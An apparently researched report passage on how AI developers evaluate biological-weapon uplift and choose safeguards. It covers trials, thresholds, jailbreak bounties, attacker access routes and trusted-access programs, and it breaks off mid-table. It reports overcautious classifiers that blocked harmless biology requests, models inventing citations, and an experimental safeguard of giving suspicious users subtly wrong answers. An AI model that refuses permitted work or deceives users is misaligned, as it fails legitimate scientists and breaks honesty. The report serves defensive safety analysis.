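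The comparison with people also depends on the resources each side has. MCNAIR estimates that the participants in the 57-person test had two to ten times the resources of Mythos 5.1, based on what their time and the model's computing would cost. Models often do better on hard problems when they can use more computing power, so the test may have understated what a well-funded attacker could get from the model. Anthropic could check this by showing how the score changes as the model's budget increases.

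OpenAI has tried to measure scientific judgement more directly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have learned the answers from published papers. With so few results, however, a single lucky or unlucky prediction could noticeably affect the score. In another OpenAI test, models develop new methods for computational biology, and graders score accuracy and novelty separately because an original method might not work and an accurate one might copy an existing approach.

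Expert red-teaming covers more of the scenario but relies heavily on individual judgement. The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With only three chemists, it's hard to know whether the third was an outlier or had noticed something the others missed.

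The experts also found weaknesses that a score might not show. The model rarely produced new ideas, tended to return to the same design, and gave optimistic plans that it revised only when someone challenged them. People with enough knowledge to challenge it caught more of its mistakes. This was part of Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, because the model can't replace an expert if a team still needs one to check its work.

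When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

OpenAI has also tested a scenario outside Anthropic's two main ones, in which an attacker without specialist knowledge looks for a novel threat. Turner reports that OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to give GPT-6.2 Astra short, open-ended prompts, as such an attacker might. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. OpenAI withheld the details as an attention hazard, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was.

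Another test for GPT-6.2 Astra involved simulated laboratory work that would take several weeks in reality. The model had to plan experiments on harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without human guidance. The test comes closer to the full research process than a question set does, although a simulation may leave out problems that would stop a real project. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for what level of performance would cause concern.

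## What do evaluation results show about real-world risk?

OpenAI's missing threshold for simulated laboratory work is one case of a wider problem. Evaluators can measure how well a model does a task, but developers need to know how much the model raises the chance of a catastrophe. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. It draws on hundreds of papers, including work on question sets, uplift trials, DNA synthesis screening and developers' safety frameworks.

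### From a score to a risk

In the known-weapon scenario, a high test score implies a higher risk of attack only if several other claims are true:

1. The test measures a skill that a real project would need.
2. A novice could get the same quality of help from the model.
3. The novice could turn that help into successful laboratory work.
4. The step was a bottleneck, so more people would now complete the whole route.
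5. Some of those people would try.

The first claim can be wrong because evaluators use harmless proxy tasks, which may be easier or harder than the real ones. Anthropic plans to retire one of its automated DNA design tests because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work. The automatic grader can reject an approach that might succeed and accept one that would fail.

Even a good proxy is better at ruling out danger than at proving it. If a project requires a certain skill, a low score on a test of that skill is reassuring, because a model that lacks the skill can't supply it. A high score shows only that one obstacle has become smaller. Anthropic describes its tests of biological sequence design as necessary but insufficient indicators. As models pass more of these tests, developers have fewer low scores to reassure them, but still no proof of danger.

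Tests also stop being useful when nearly every model passes them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this at RAND with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common version of the theory, the chance that a model passes a task is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the model's ability.
- b is the task's difficulty.
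- a is how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones.

The information a task provides about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's probability of passing and a is how sharply the task distinguishes between levels of ability. This is 0.25a² for a task the model passes half the time, but only about 0.02a² for one it passes 98% of the time. An evaluator would need about 13 of the easier tasks to learn as much as from one harder task.

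Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that in theory matter more for real-world risk. A model's average score could therefore rise by only a few points even if the model improved a great deal on those tasks.

The later claims are harder to test. Evaluators need human participants to check the second and third, and an analysis of the whole route to check the fourth. No test of a model can measure how many people would attempt an attack, although Righetti's estimates were very sensitive to that number.

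### The evidence in 2024

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued that determining whether AI increases biological risk requires a sound threat model and a robust way to test it, and concluded that the field had neither.

For language models, the review found four studies of whether chatbots helped people gather information or plan an attack. The earliest, from 2023, involved students without scientific training and had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether a chatbot was more useful than a search engine. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 both made that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but gave few details. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, took part in three of the four studies.

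All four covered only information and planning. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected this kind of help to the later stages of an attack, which require equipment, materials and practical skill. They were also sceptical about specialised biological tools, whose predictions were often hard to use outside simulations.

They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but the evidence was too weak to support this, since a small study that finds no significant benefit may have missed one. Their criticism of the methods has held up better. They asked for analysis of the whole route to harm, clear control groups and realistic conditions, and later researchers have tried to provide some of these. Their advice to focus on biology-specific models instead of general-purpose ones looks weaker now that general-purpose models outscore virologists on troubleshooting questions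 and can operate some biological tools.

### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

Much of the remaining disagreement concerns tacit knowledge. The best argument that it is a strong barrier is that written instructions leave out a great deal. A beginner may contaminate a sample without noticing, or fail to see that cells look unhealthy, and correct advice does little for someone who can't tell that anything has gone wrong. Even state weapons programmes with money and trained staff ran into technical problems. On this view, a chatbot removes the easier obstacles but not the hardest one.

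Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this barrier is weaker than safety assessments assume, and that relying on it creates a false sense of security. They base their case partly on historical examples, describing an extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. From these examples, they identify elements of success in technical projects that a language model can put into words.

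Researchers questioned three models from 2024 about producing a live virus. They judged the models' guidance accurate and concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

The historical argument is useful because it shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skills without the usual training. But one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and making an explosive is a different kind of work from growing a virus. The conversations with models are also weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests, because they showed that models could give accurate instructions but not that a novice could follow them in a laboratory.

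The dispute also combines the question of how hard tacit knowledge is to acquire with the question of how much AI helps novices acquire it. Tacit knowledge might be easier to acquire than experts think, and AI might still add little because novices can already learn it in other ways. The largest laboratory trial so far provides some evidence for both possibilities.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), mainly at the research organisation Active Site, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers.

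The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

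The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 0.025 |

Here a P value is the chance of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The P value in the last row is low, but it is weak evidence that AI helped because Hong and colleagues made many comparisons.

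So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore also looked at partial progress. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical model gave an estimated 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, a modest benefit fits the data better than none, and a very large one looks unlikely for these models and users.

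The results partly support Brent and McKelvey on tacit knowledge. Growing cells depends heavily on careful technique and visual judgement, yet more than half of the group without AI succeeded, far more than the researchers had expected. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Video demonstrations may convey some of the skill that experts assumed people could learn only from a mentor. If so, novices could get much of that help without AI.

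DNA assembly was harder for the models. They often gave participants the wrong sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. These are mostly errors of knowledge and reasoning, which better models could plausibly avoid even if participants' manual lab skills stayed the same. The trial's low completion rates are therefore a poor guide to what newer models could do.

People also didn't always know how to get good help. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

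### What the trial can and cannot settle

The trial is relevant only to the middle steps of the known-weapon scenario. Participants didn't have to equip a laboratory, obtain materials, combine the tasks into one project or deploy a weapon, as a real attacker would. But they had at most 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home, while the attacker in Anthropic's scenario has months. Their four hours of training in using the models might also be much less practice than a determined attacker would get.

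The result can be compared with one factor in Righetti's estimate, the share of people who could make a virus under good laboratory conditions. Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, supposed that a future AI system would raise this share among STEM graduates by ten percentage points. In the trial, the AI group did 1.4 points worse. A standard 95% interval calculated from the counts is about 10 points worse to 7 points better, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of Righetti's hypothetical system.

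Results differ for tasks that people do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline.

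These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial, because AI can greatly improve a novice's written answers without improving their laboratory work nearly as much. Models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices probably didn't get all the help the models could give. They should get more of it if users become more skilled or models need less prompting. The gap between written answers and laboratory results may then narrow too, though it is unclear by how much.

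The models have also changed a lot. Developers had already released newer ones when Hong and colleagues published their paper, six months after the last session. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 17 points higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than OpenAI's o3, one of the models participants could use. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, an essay by one of the trial's organisers also published by METR (2026), concludes that long trials don't fit commercial release schedules. It recommends running a separate series of trials, ideally every six months, to check whether benchmark scores still predict anything useful. The main obstacle, ahead of cost, is finding people who can run them. Trials of expert uplift will be much harder to design, so the essay recommends starting pilots now. It is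 also unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

More trials would be valuable even if they found no clear benefit. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. But developers have to decide about each new model before anyone can run an eight-week study of it.

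### When a developer can't rule it out

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help to require the stronger set of protections it called ASL-3, so it released the model with them. The relevant threat model was close to what is now CB-1.

The planning trial behind part of this decision had only eight to ten people per group, each with up to two days to write a plan, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). In a group of ten, two people scoring 35 points higher would have raised the average from 63% to 70%, enough to reach Anthropic's threshold. Because so few people could change the result, it made sense to act before the threshold was reached.

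Anthropic still takes this approach to CB-1. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that it would treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. This limits the damage if the tests understate the risk, but if they overstate it, legitimate scientists can face unnecessary restrictions.

For CB-2, Anthropic in effect reverses the burden of proof by looking for evidence that a model can replace scarce experts and treating important weaknesses as reasons to conclude that it can't. The evidence for Mythos 5 was strong enough to make this approach uncomfortable. Anthropic placed the model "near the border" of the threshold and thought it might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

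### The case for and against Mythos 5

Anthropic's strongest evidence for CB-2 capabilities came from an earlier version of the crop-protection exercise it later used for Mythos 5.1. Six biologists each worked with an AI specialist and the model. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

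Several experts who tested the model also reported that it did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant. In a separate trial, five teams used it to develop catastrophic scenarios and reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan they produced had critical gaps.

Anthropic decided that the model fell short mainly because it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and because its strategic judgement was poor. For example, it sometimes detected a flaw in a plan and carried on anyway, and it missed how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic also could not test in practice whether the designs would work.

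Two broader considerations influenced the decision. One was that AI models often do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, which Anthropic had seen most clearly in software engineering. The other was that getting the best scientific work out of a model takes expertise in both science and AI.

A novice might struggle to get good results from a model, as many in the laboratory trial did. That difficulty is less reassuring in the novel-weapon scenario than in the known-weapon one, because the CB-2 attacker is a well-resourced team that could hire people who know how to use AI. Anthropic's own exercise paired every biologist with such a person. In its chemical tests, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model.

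Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert weapons team and materially increase its chances of success. It rated the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons as low, with significant uncertainty, but higher than for any previous model. It added biology restrictions to Fable 5, the generally available version, although it had decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

This was a reasonable response to uncertain evidence, but it also blocked harmless requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that, to reduce these false alarms, Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to Fable 5 by about 85% in August, while still barring work in areas such as virology.

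### Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

The next two decisions had the same outcome. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the additional restrictions. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, quotes the main findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

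Anthropic used team exercises for all three models, but the results don't form a clear trend.

| Model | Participants | Generalists and specialists | Estimated time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Six biologists, each with an AI specialist | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team | 40 to 95 working days |
| Mythos 5.1 | Five biologists, each with an AI specialist | Specialist teams scored slightly higher | Not reported |
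| Mythos 5.2 | 16 people in each of two scenarios | A specialist team wrote the highest-rated report | 15 working days |

The first two exercises used the same problem. Generalists won with Mythos 5, but specialists had a small advantage with a newer and slightly more capable model, so the change probably reflects who took part more than what the models could do. Even if expertise made no difference once people had the model, generalist teams would take the top two of six places one time in five by chance. Six teams are too few to distinguish reliably between specialists having no advantage and having a modest one.

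The time estimates can't measure progress across these models either, because the tasks for Mythos 5.2 were different. A comparison with Opus 5.5 is more useful. Graders estimated that work done with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 working days without the model, compared with 15 days for work done with Mythos 5.2.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked its science and engineering fellows to try to design a novel or enhanced agent. The model contributed substantially to the design work, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows found they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

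Some weaknesses changed between releases. Mythos 5 sometimes invented citations. Mythos 5.1 almost never did, but it occasionally misrepresented the findings of real papers, which takes more knowledge to catch. These errors still counted against the model as a replacement for an expert. But the change between releases shows how quickly a particular weakness can disappear, so a judgement that a model falls short may not hold for the next release.

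MCNAIR's reviewers agreed, from the public evidence, that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to cross CB-2. They were less satisfied with Anthropic's decision process, which relied heavily on the subjective judgements of possibly fewer than ten experts. They also found it highly concerning that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside evaluators a version of the model to assess for other risks.

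Their criticism is persuasive because Anthropic's decision relied heavily on expert judgement, the part of the evidence that outsiders can least easily reproduce. Anthropic did so because it regards its automated tests as insufficient on their own. It also acknowledged that the version its experts tested may have had more pronounced weaknesses than the final model, which modestly reduced its confidence.

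The results for Mythos 5.2 can also be interpreted in more than one way. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which suggests that the model was far from completing a project. But teams also had problems with the software around the model, and a well-funded attacker could spend much longer than the teams' 16 hours fixing them. Most participants, 13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other, thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model.

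Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but wants Anthropic to explain what result would have changed its decision. He doubts that Anthropic's methods will detect a major advance before it happens. His doubt is reasonable because each model improves a little and each decision rests on an overall judgement. Anthropic restricts models before they cross CB-2, which makes a late decision less dangerous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that it did so again with the latest release, offering Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards, to everyone and Mythos 5.2 only to approved applicants.

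### OpenAI's High level

OpenAI took a similar position on the known-weapon scenario in July 2025 when, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. As with CB-1, it chose to risk adding unnecessary safeguards rather than risk releasing a dangerous model without them.

Once a developer treats its models as High, more evidence that they can help novices changes little, and the remaining decisions concern the Critical level above it. Several tests in the system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, are relevant to those decisions. They cover scientific judgement, the search for novel threats and long laboratory projects without human guidance. However, some of them, like Anthropic's, rely on very few experts or results.

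OpenAI has not set a threshold for its simulated laboratory test, so no result on that test would commit it to a different decision. It could set a provisional threshold now and revise it when laboratory trials show how well the simulation predicts real work.

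## How do scenarios decide which safeguards are used?

Anthropic and OpenAI both added biological safeguards before they were sure their models needed them. The choice of which safeguards to build depends on who the attacker is and how much help the attacker needs. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* explains this reasoning in unusual detail for the known-weapon scenario.

The scenario partly determines which models get strong protection. In Anthropic's planning trial, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of about 1.7, well below the 2.8 threshold for stronger protections. Anthropic reasoned that even an attacker with full access to Sonnet 4 or less capable models would gain little, so in February these models had only basic protections, such as usage rules and refusal training. Its more capable models also had real-time classifiers and tighter security for their weights.

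### Why sustained help matters most

Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need guidance for weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work on many different questions without making the model's answers worse. It calls these "highly effective universal jailbreaks". A non-expert who gets only vague and unreliable answers would probably still struggle to finish a long project.

Because of this priority, Anthropic pays outside testers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and less for a narrower one. More than 100 people take part in an average month. Anthropic's response to a weakness depends partly on how widely known the method is, how many questions the method works on and how much it degrades the answers, whereas a developer that feared single answers would have to treat every leak as urgent.

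Anthropic also estimated how often its safeguards might fail, and expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a six-month project, that could mean 18 to 36 days, which is plenty of time to ask dozens of questions. The argument therefore works only if novices can't ask everything in advance, because many problems appear only once the work is under way.

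The same assumption seems to favour checking records afterwards, known as "offline monitoring", since someone who returns for weeks leaves a longer record than someone who asks one question. Yet by February Anthropic had given this less priority, saying it hadn't found it actionable enough. That is an odd gap in a design meant to stop persistent users, whose behaviour may look worrying only across many conversations.

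### What if one answer is enough?

Anthropic expects its safeguards to retain some value even if short interactions turn out to help attackers significantly, because its classifiers are meant to block every use of concern, including brief ones. Many jailbreaks also made the model much less capable in Anthropic's limited testing. But the company would be less confident in its defences, and it would need to change how it decides which weaknesses to fix first.

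thezvi accepts that sustained help probably raises the risk more than a single interaction does. He argues, though, that one interaction could still provide substantial uplift if an attacker has only one or a few bottlenecks. He also doubts that a model's poor strategic judgement offers much protection here, because the attacker may have a sound strategy and lack only a specific piece of knowledge.

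Which side is right depends largely on the actor. If a project has ten difficult steps, a novice who would fail at eight of them needs help repeatedly, so cutting off sustained access should work well. But a trained scientist who would fail at only one might need just a single good answer. The assumption is therefore most plausible for the novice in the known-weapon scenario, and least plausible for the skilled individual who falls between Anthropic's two scenarios. The misuse cases that CBS News reported in September involved scientists, so developers can't treat this as a remote possibility. To stop such a person, they would have to block individual answers, including many that legitimate researchers need.

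### A map from access routes to safeguards

Grouping the seven published variants of Anthropic's known-weapon scenario by type of access shows which safeguard is meant to stop each one.

| Type of access | Variant | Main safeguards | Anthropic's view in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Attacker uses a publicly known jailbreak | Classifiers, rewards for reporting weaknesses, searches for public jailbreaks, rapid fixes | Most likely variant, but such jailbreaks are rare |
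| Public product | Attacker finds a private jailbreak | Classifiers, and fixes that may also cover undiscovered weaknesses | Plausible |
| Public product | Attacker gets a private jailbreak from someone else | Classifiers, rewards for reporting weaknesses, monitoring of black markets | Unlikely |
| Public product | Attacker learns enough from seemingly harmless questions | Classifiers designed to limit this | Unlikely |
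| Trusted account | Attacker gains approval or misuses an approved customer's access | Vetting, security requirements, monitoring of use and of leaked credentials | Unlikely, though not implausible |
| Stolen weights | Attacker steals the model | Weight security | Very challenging for most attackers |
| Stolen weights | Someone else steals the model and distributes it | Weight security, and action to shut down the copy | Unlikely |

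Four of the seven variants depend heavily on the classifiers, so one weakness in them could expose several routes at once. Weight security is a separate safeguard, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. That limit is reasonable for the known-weapon scenario, in which the attackers have modest means, but much less reassuring for novel weapons, because Anthropic's scenario for those includes secret state programmes.

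The trusted-account route will probably need more attention over time. Anthropic expects to exempt more users from its classifiers, and each exemption creates another account that someone could misuse.

A map like this also covers only the routes people thought to include. According to The Next Web, the February version omitted the platforms contractors used to give feedback on Claude's answers, and those platforms were running without the biological classifiers at the time.

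### Safeguards inside and outside the model

Anthropic's map starts from the attacker's route, while the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by what they do.

| Function | How it reduces misuse | Examples | A main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model or removes it | Filtering training data, "unlearning" | Much of the same knowledge is useful for medicine |
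| Behavioural alignment | Trains a model to decline dangerous requests | Refusal training | Jailbreaks can bypass it |
| Detection and intervention | Finds signs of misuse and responds | Classifiers, account monitoring | False alarms can block legitimate research |
| Access control | Limits who can use a model or some of its abilities | Staged release, identity checks | Checks add delay and raise privacy concerns |
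| Support for the wider ecosystem | Helps other organisations stop an attack | DNA synthesis screening, vetting of laboratory staff, export controls | Success depends on organisations the developer doesn't control |

The Forum also sorts safeguards by where they operate. Model-level safeguards change the model itself, system-level safeguards such as classifiers operate around it, and societal safeguards work outside the developer's product. This distinction matters when a scenario involves stolen or published weights, because people who have the weights can run the model without the developer's system-level safeguards.

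The taxonomy covers only misuse by people with legitimate access to a model, so it leaves out weight security. A developer that used it as a checklist could neglect the last two rows of Anthropic's map.

Some of the listed safeguards are experimental. For example, a developer could train a model to give subtly wrong instructions for dangerous procedures, or quietly slow down and degrade its answers to a suspicious user. Such answers might waste an attacker's time, but they might also waste the time of a legitimate scientist, who would know to look elsewhere if the model had refused.

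The Forum notes that even ordinary refusals may encourage malicious users to vary their approach, which makes misuse harder to detect. Monitoring can complement refusals or sometimes replace them. A developer that expects an attacker to return for months might allow some early exchanges to improve its chances of identifying that person. This would be a bad choice if one answer could give the attacker enough help.

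The Forum recommends choosing safeguards for specific, plausible scenarios and combining several that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Refusal training and a classifier might both miss a dangerous request that looks like ordinary research. A company that screens DNA orders examines the sequence and the customer instead, so it has a separate chance to notice the danger. Its screening can also stop an attacker who used another developer's model, or no AI at all.

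AI developers can support synthesis screening by sharing what they know about misuse and helping to build better screening tools, but they can't make every supplier use them. In July 2025, the Forum noted that the law did not require screening and that some suppliers didn't do it.

### Fable 5 and the cost to science

In 2025, Anthropic said it wanted to target only the most harmful misuse, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. In June 2026, it launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries.

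A change in the main scenario helps explain the difference. The earlier safeguards mostly addressed novices seeking known weapons. By 2026, Anthropic was also worried about sophisticated actors, including state weapons programmes, that know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A narrow filter is unlikely to catch them if their requests resemble those of a vaccine laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

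When a classifier flags a biology request, Fable 5 passes it to a less capable model. This fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch (HLTH, 2026) and Opus 5 by August. The user still gets help, which is less disruptive than a refusal. But the fallback protects the public only if the weaker model would help an attacker much less than Fable 5 would, so Anthropic needs to check this again whenever it upgrades the weaker model.

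Anthropic knew that the initial filter would block many harmless questions. It could have delayed Fable 5 for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter, but it chose to make the model available for other work and accept the disruption to biology users. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. Constantin reports that benign requests stopped some users' sessions partway through a task.

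Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted from restricted content. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In tests across its products, the August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework, and give clinicians more support.

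It still passed on requests in dual-use areas, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Fallbacks fell by 85% overall, but not necessarily for every user. If most of the earlier fallbacks came from patients' and students' questions, the total could fall sharply while a virologist noticed almost no change.

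Readers also can't infer much about safety from the 85% figure. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish a detection rate. It deliberately kept a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. The right margin depends on the scenario, because a developer that thinks one missed request could contribute to a catastrophe will accept many more false alarms.

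Later test results suggest that the restrictions affect some sciences much more than others. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions for approved users. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. For protein design, Anthropic reports a score only for Mythos, because Fable's safeguards interfere with that work. An average across the sciences can therefore hide a large effect on biologists' work.

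A temporary broad block was defensible for a model that Anthropic thought was close to its novel-weapon threshold. Making it permanent would be harder to justify, because the researchers who lose most include those working on vaccines and treatments. Their losses are also hard to count, since nobody records the experiments that a better model would have made possible.

### Trusted access

A classifier judges the content of a request, but a request about growing a virus may look the same whether it comes from a vaccine developer or an attacker. With trusted access, the AI developer also considers who is asking, and can check the person's employer, their stated purpose and the security of their laboratory's accounts.

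In May 2025, Anthropic was already manually vetting users who wanted access without the classifiers. It considered whether their organisations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected their information. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. A separate government product served people with US security clearances on classified networks, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions.

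In November 2025, Anthropic began granting exemptions at large organisations only to individual employees who could show that they needed one. Previously, an exemption covered everyone at an approved organisation. The change reduces the number of accounts an attacker could exploit and makes it easier to tell who is responsible for a suspicious request. Anthropic also began considering whether an organisation's own activities could substantially increase the risk of harm.

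Scientists can now apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved users get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards, though some restrictions remain. By default, Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. This lets it look back at some past use, an ability it valued less in February, but 30 days covers only part of a project that lasts for months.

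Keeping records can be a problem for companies with confidential research. Anthropic is developing a system that would run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. If it works, customers will be able to use the strongest models and keep their research confidential.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also gives selected institutions a less restricted service, after considering indicators such as their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for their organisation, and a research purpose that fits its mission.

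These checks should work best against the novice in the known-weapon scenario, who is unlikely to have a laboratory or a credible research purpose. They are weaker against a trained scientist at a real institution, and weaker still against a state that can give its staff genuine credentials. Monitoring has to continue after approval because someone with a real affiliation and a plausible reason to ask may still intend to misuse the answer.

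Developers can't rely on the sophistication of a request to judge who sent it. In its work on cyberattacks, Anthropic found that sophistication no longer reliably showed who was behind an operation, because AI lets individuals do what once took skilled teams. If the same happens in biology, an expert-sounding question will be weak evidence that the user is an expert.

Trusted access also puts more of the burden of safeguards on people without institutional backing. OpenAI's special access programme requires a service agreement, which a large pharmaceutical company can arrange more easily than an independent researcher. The Frontier Model Forum warns that identity checks may exclude legitimate users who want to remain anonymous. A developer could reduce this problem by letting universities or scientific societies vouch for small groups, but it would then depend on their checks as well as its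 own.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

OpenAI's and Google's safety frameworks both include refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers. In July 2025, these were the only safeguards that the Frontier Model Forum found in every member's framework. OpenAI's framework also lists data filtering or unlearning, and adversarial training, which trains a model to resist examples designed to make it fail.

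The frameworks don't show how strict these safeguards are in biology. The Forum found that the frameworks described general techniques without specifying which were suited to biological risks or how developers should apply them. For example, two companies could both promise to monitor requests, while one blocks most virology questions and the other blocks only explicit questions about weapons.

Google DeepMind may also accept weaker safeguards when similar public models have few protections. Anthropic measures risk in absolute terms, so it does not have this reason to weaken its safeguards.

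A common test would allow a better comparison. Independent evaluators could ask each company's public model the same legitimate biology questions and, under secure conditions, the same restricted ones. They could then report how often each model blocks useful work and how often it gives help its developer meant to prevent.

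## Do the safeguards cover the scenarios they were built for?

Testing every company's model with the same questions would partly answer this question. But to show that its safeguards cover a scenario, a developer has to show that they stop the assumed attacker across every way of accessing the model, without hindering harmless users too much.

The routes matter because an attacker needs only one. Suppose that on one route a classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests, and later monitoring misses 20% of those, so 1% get through unnoticed. If 2% of all dangerous requests take a second route where neither safeguard runs, the overall failure rate is still only about 3%, but it is 100% for anyone who can use the second route. Adding safeguards to the first route does not protect the second, so the average failure rate can be low even when one route has no protection.

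### A proposed common standard

Developers have no agreed way to measure how well their safeguards cover the scenarios they were built for. GovAI's 2026 technical report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, makes seven recommendations based on four principles.

| Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Companies' results should be comparable | 1. Report performance on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts. 2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. |
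| Results should reflect how the model is offered | 3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model. |
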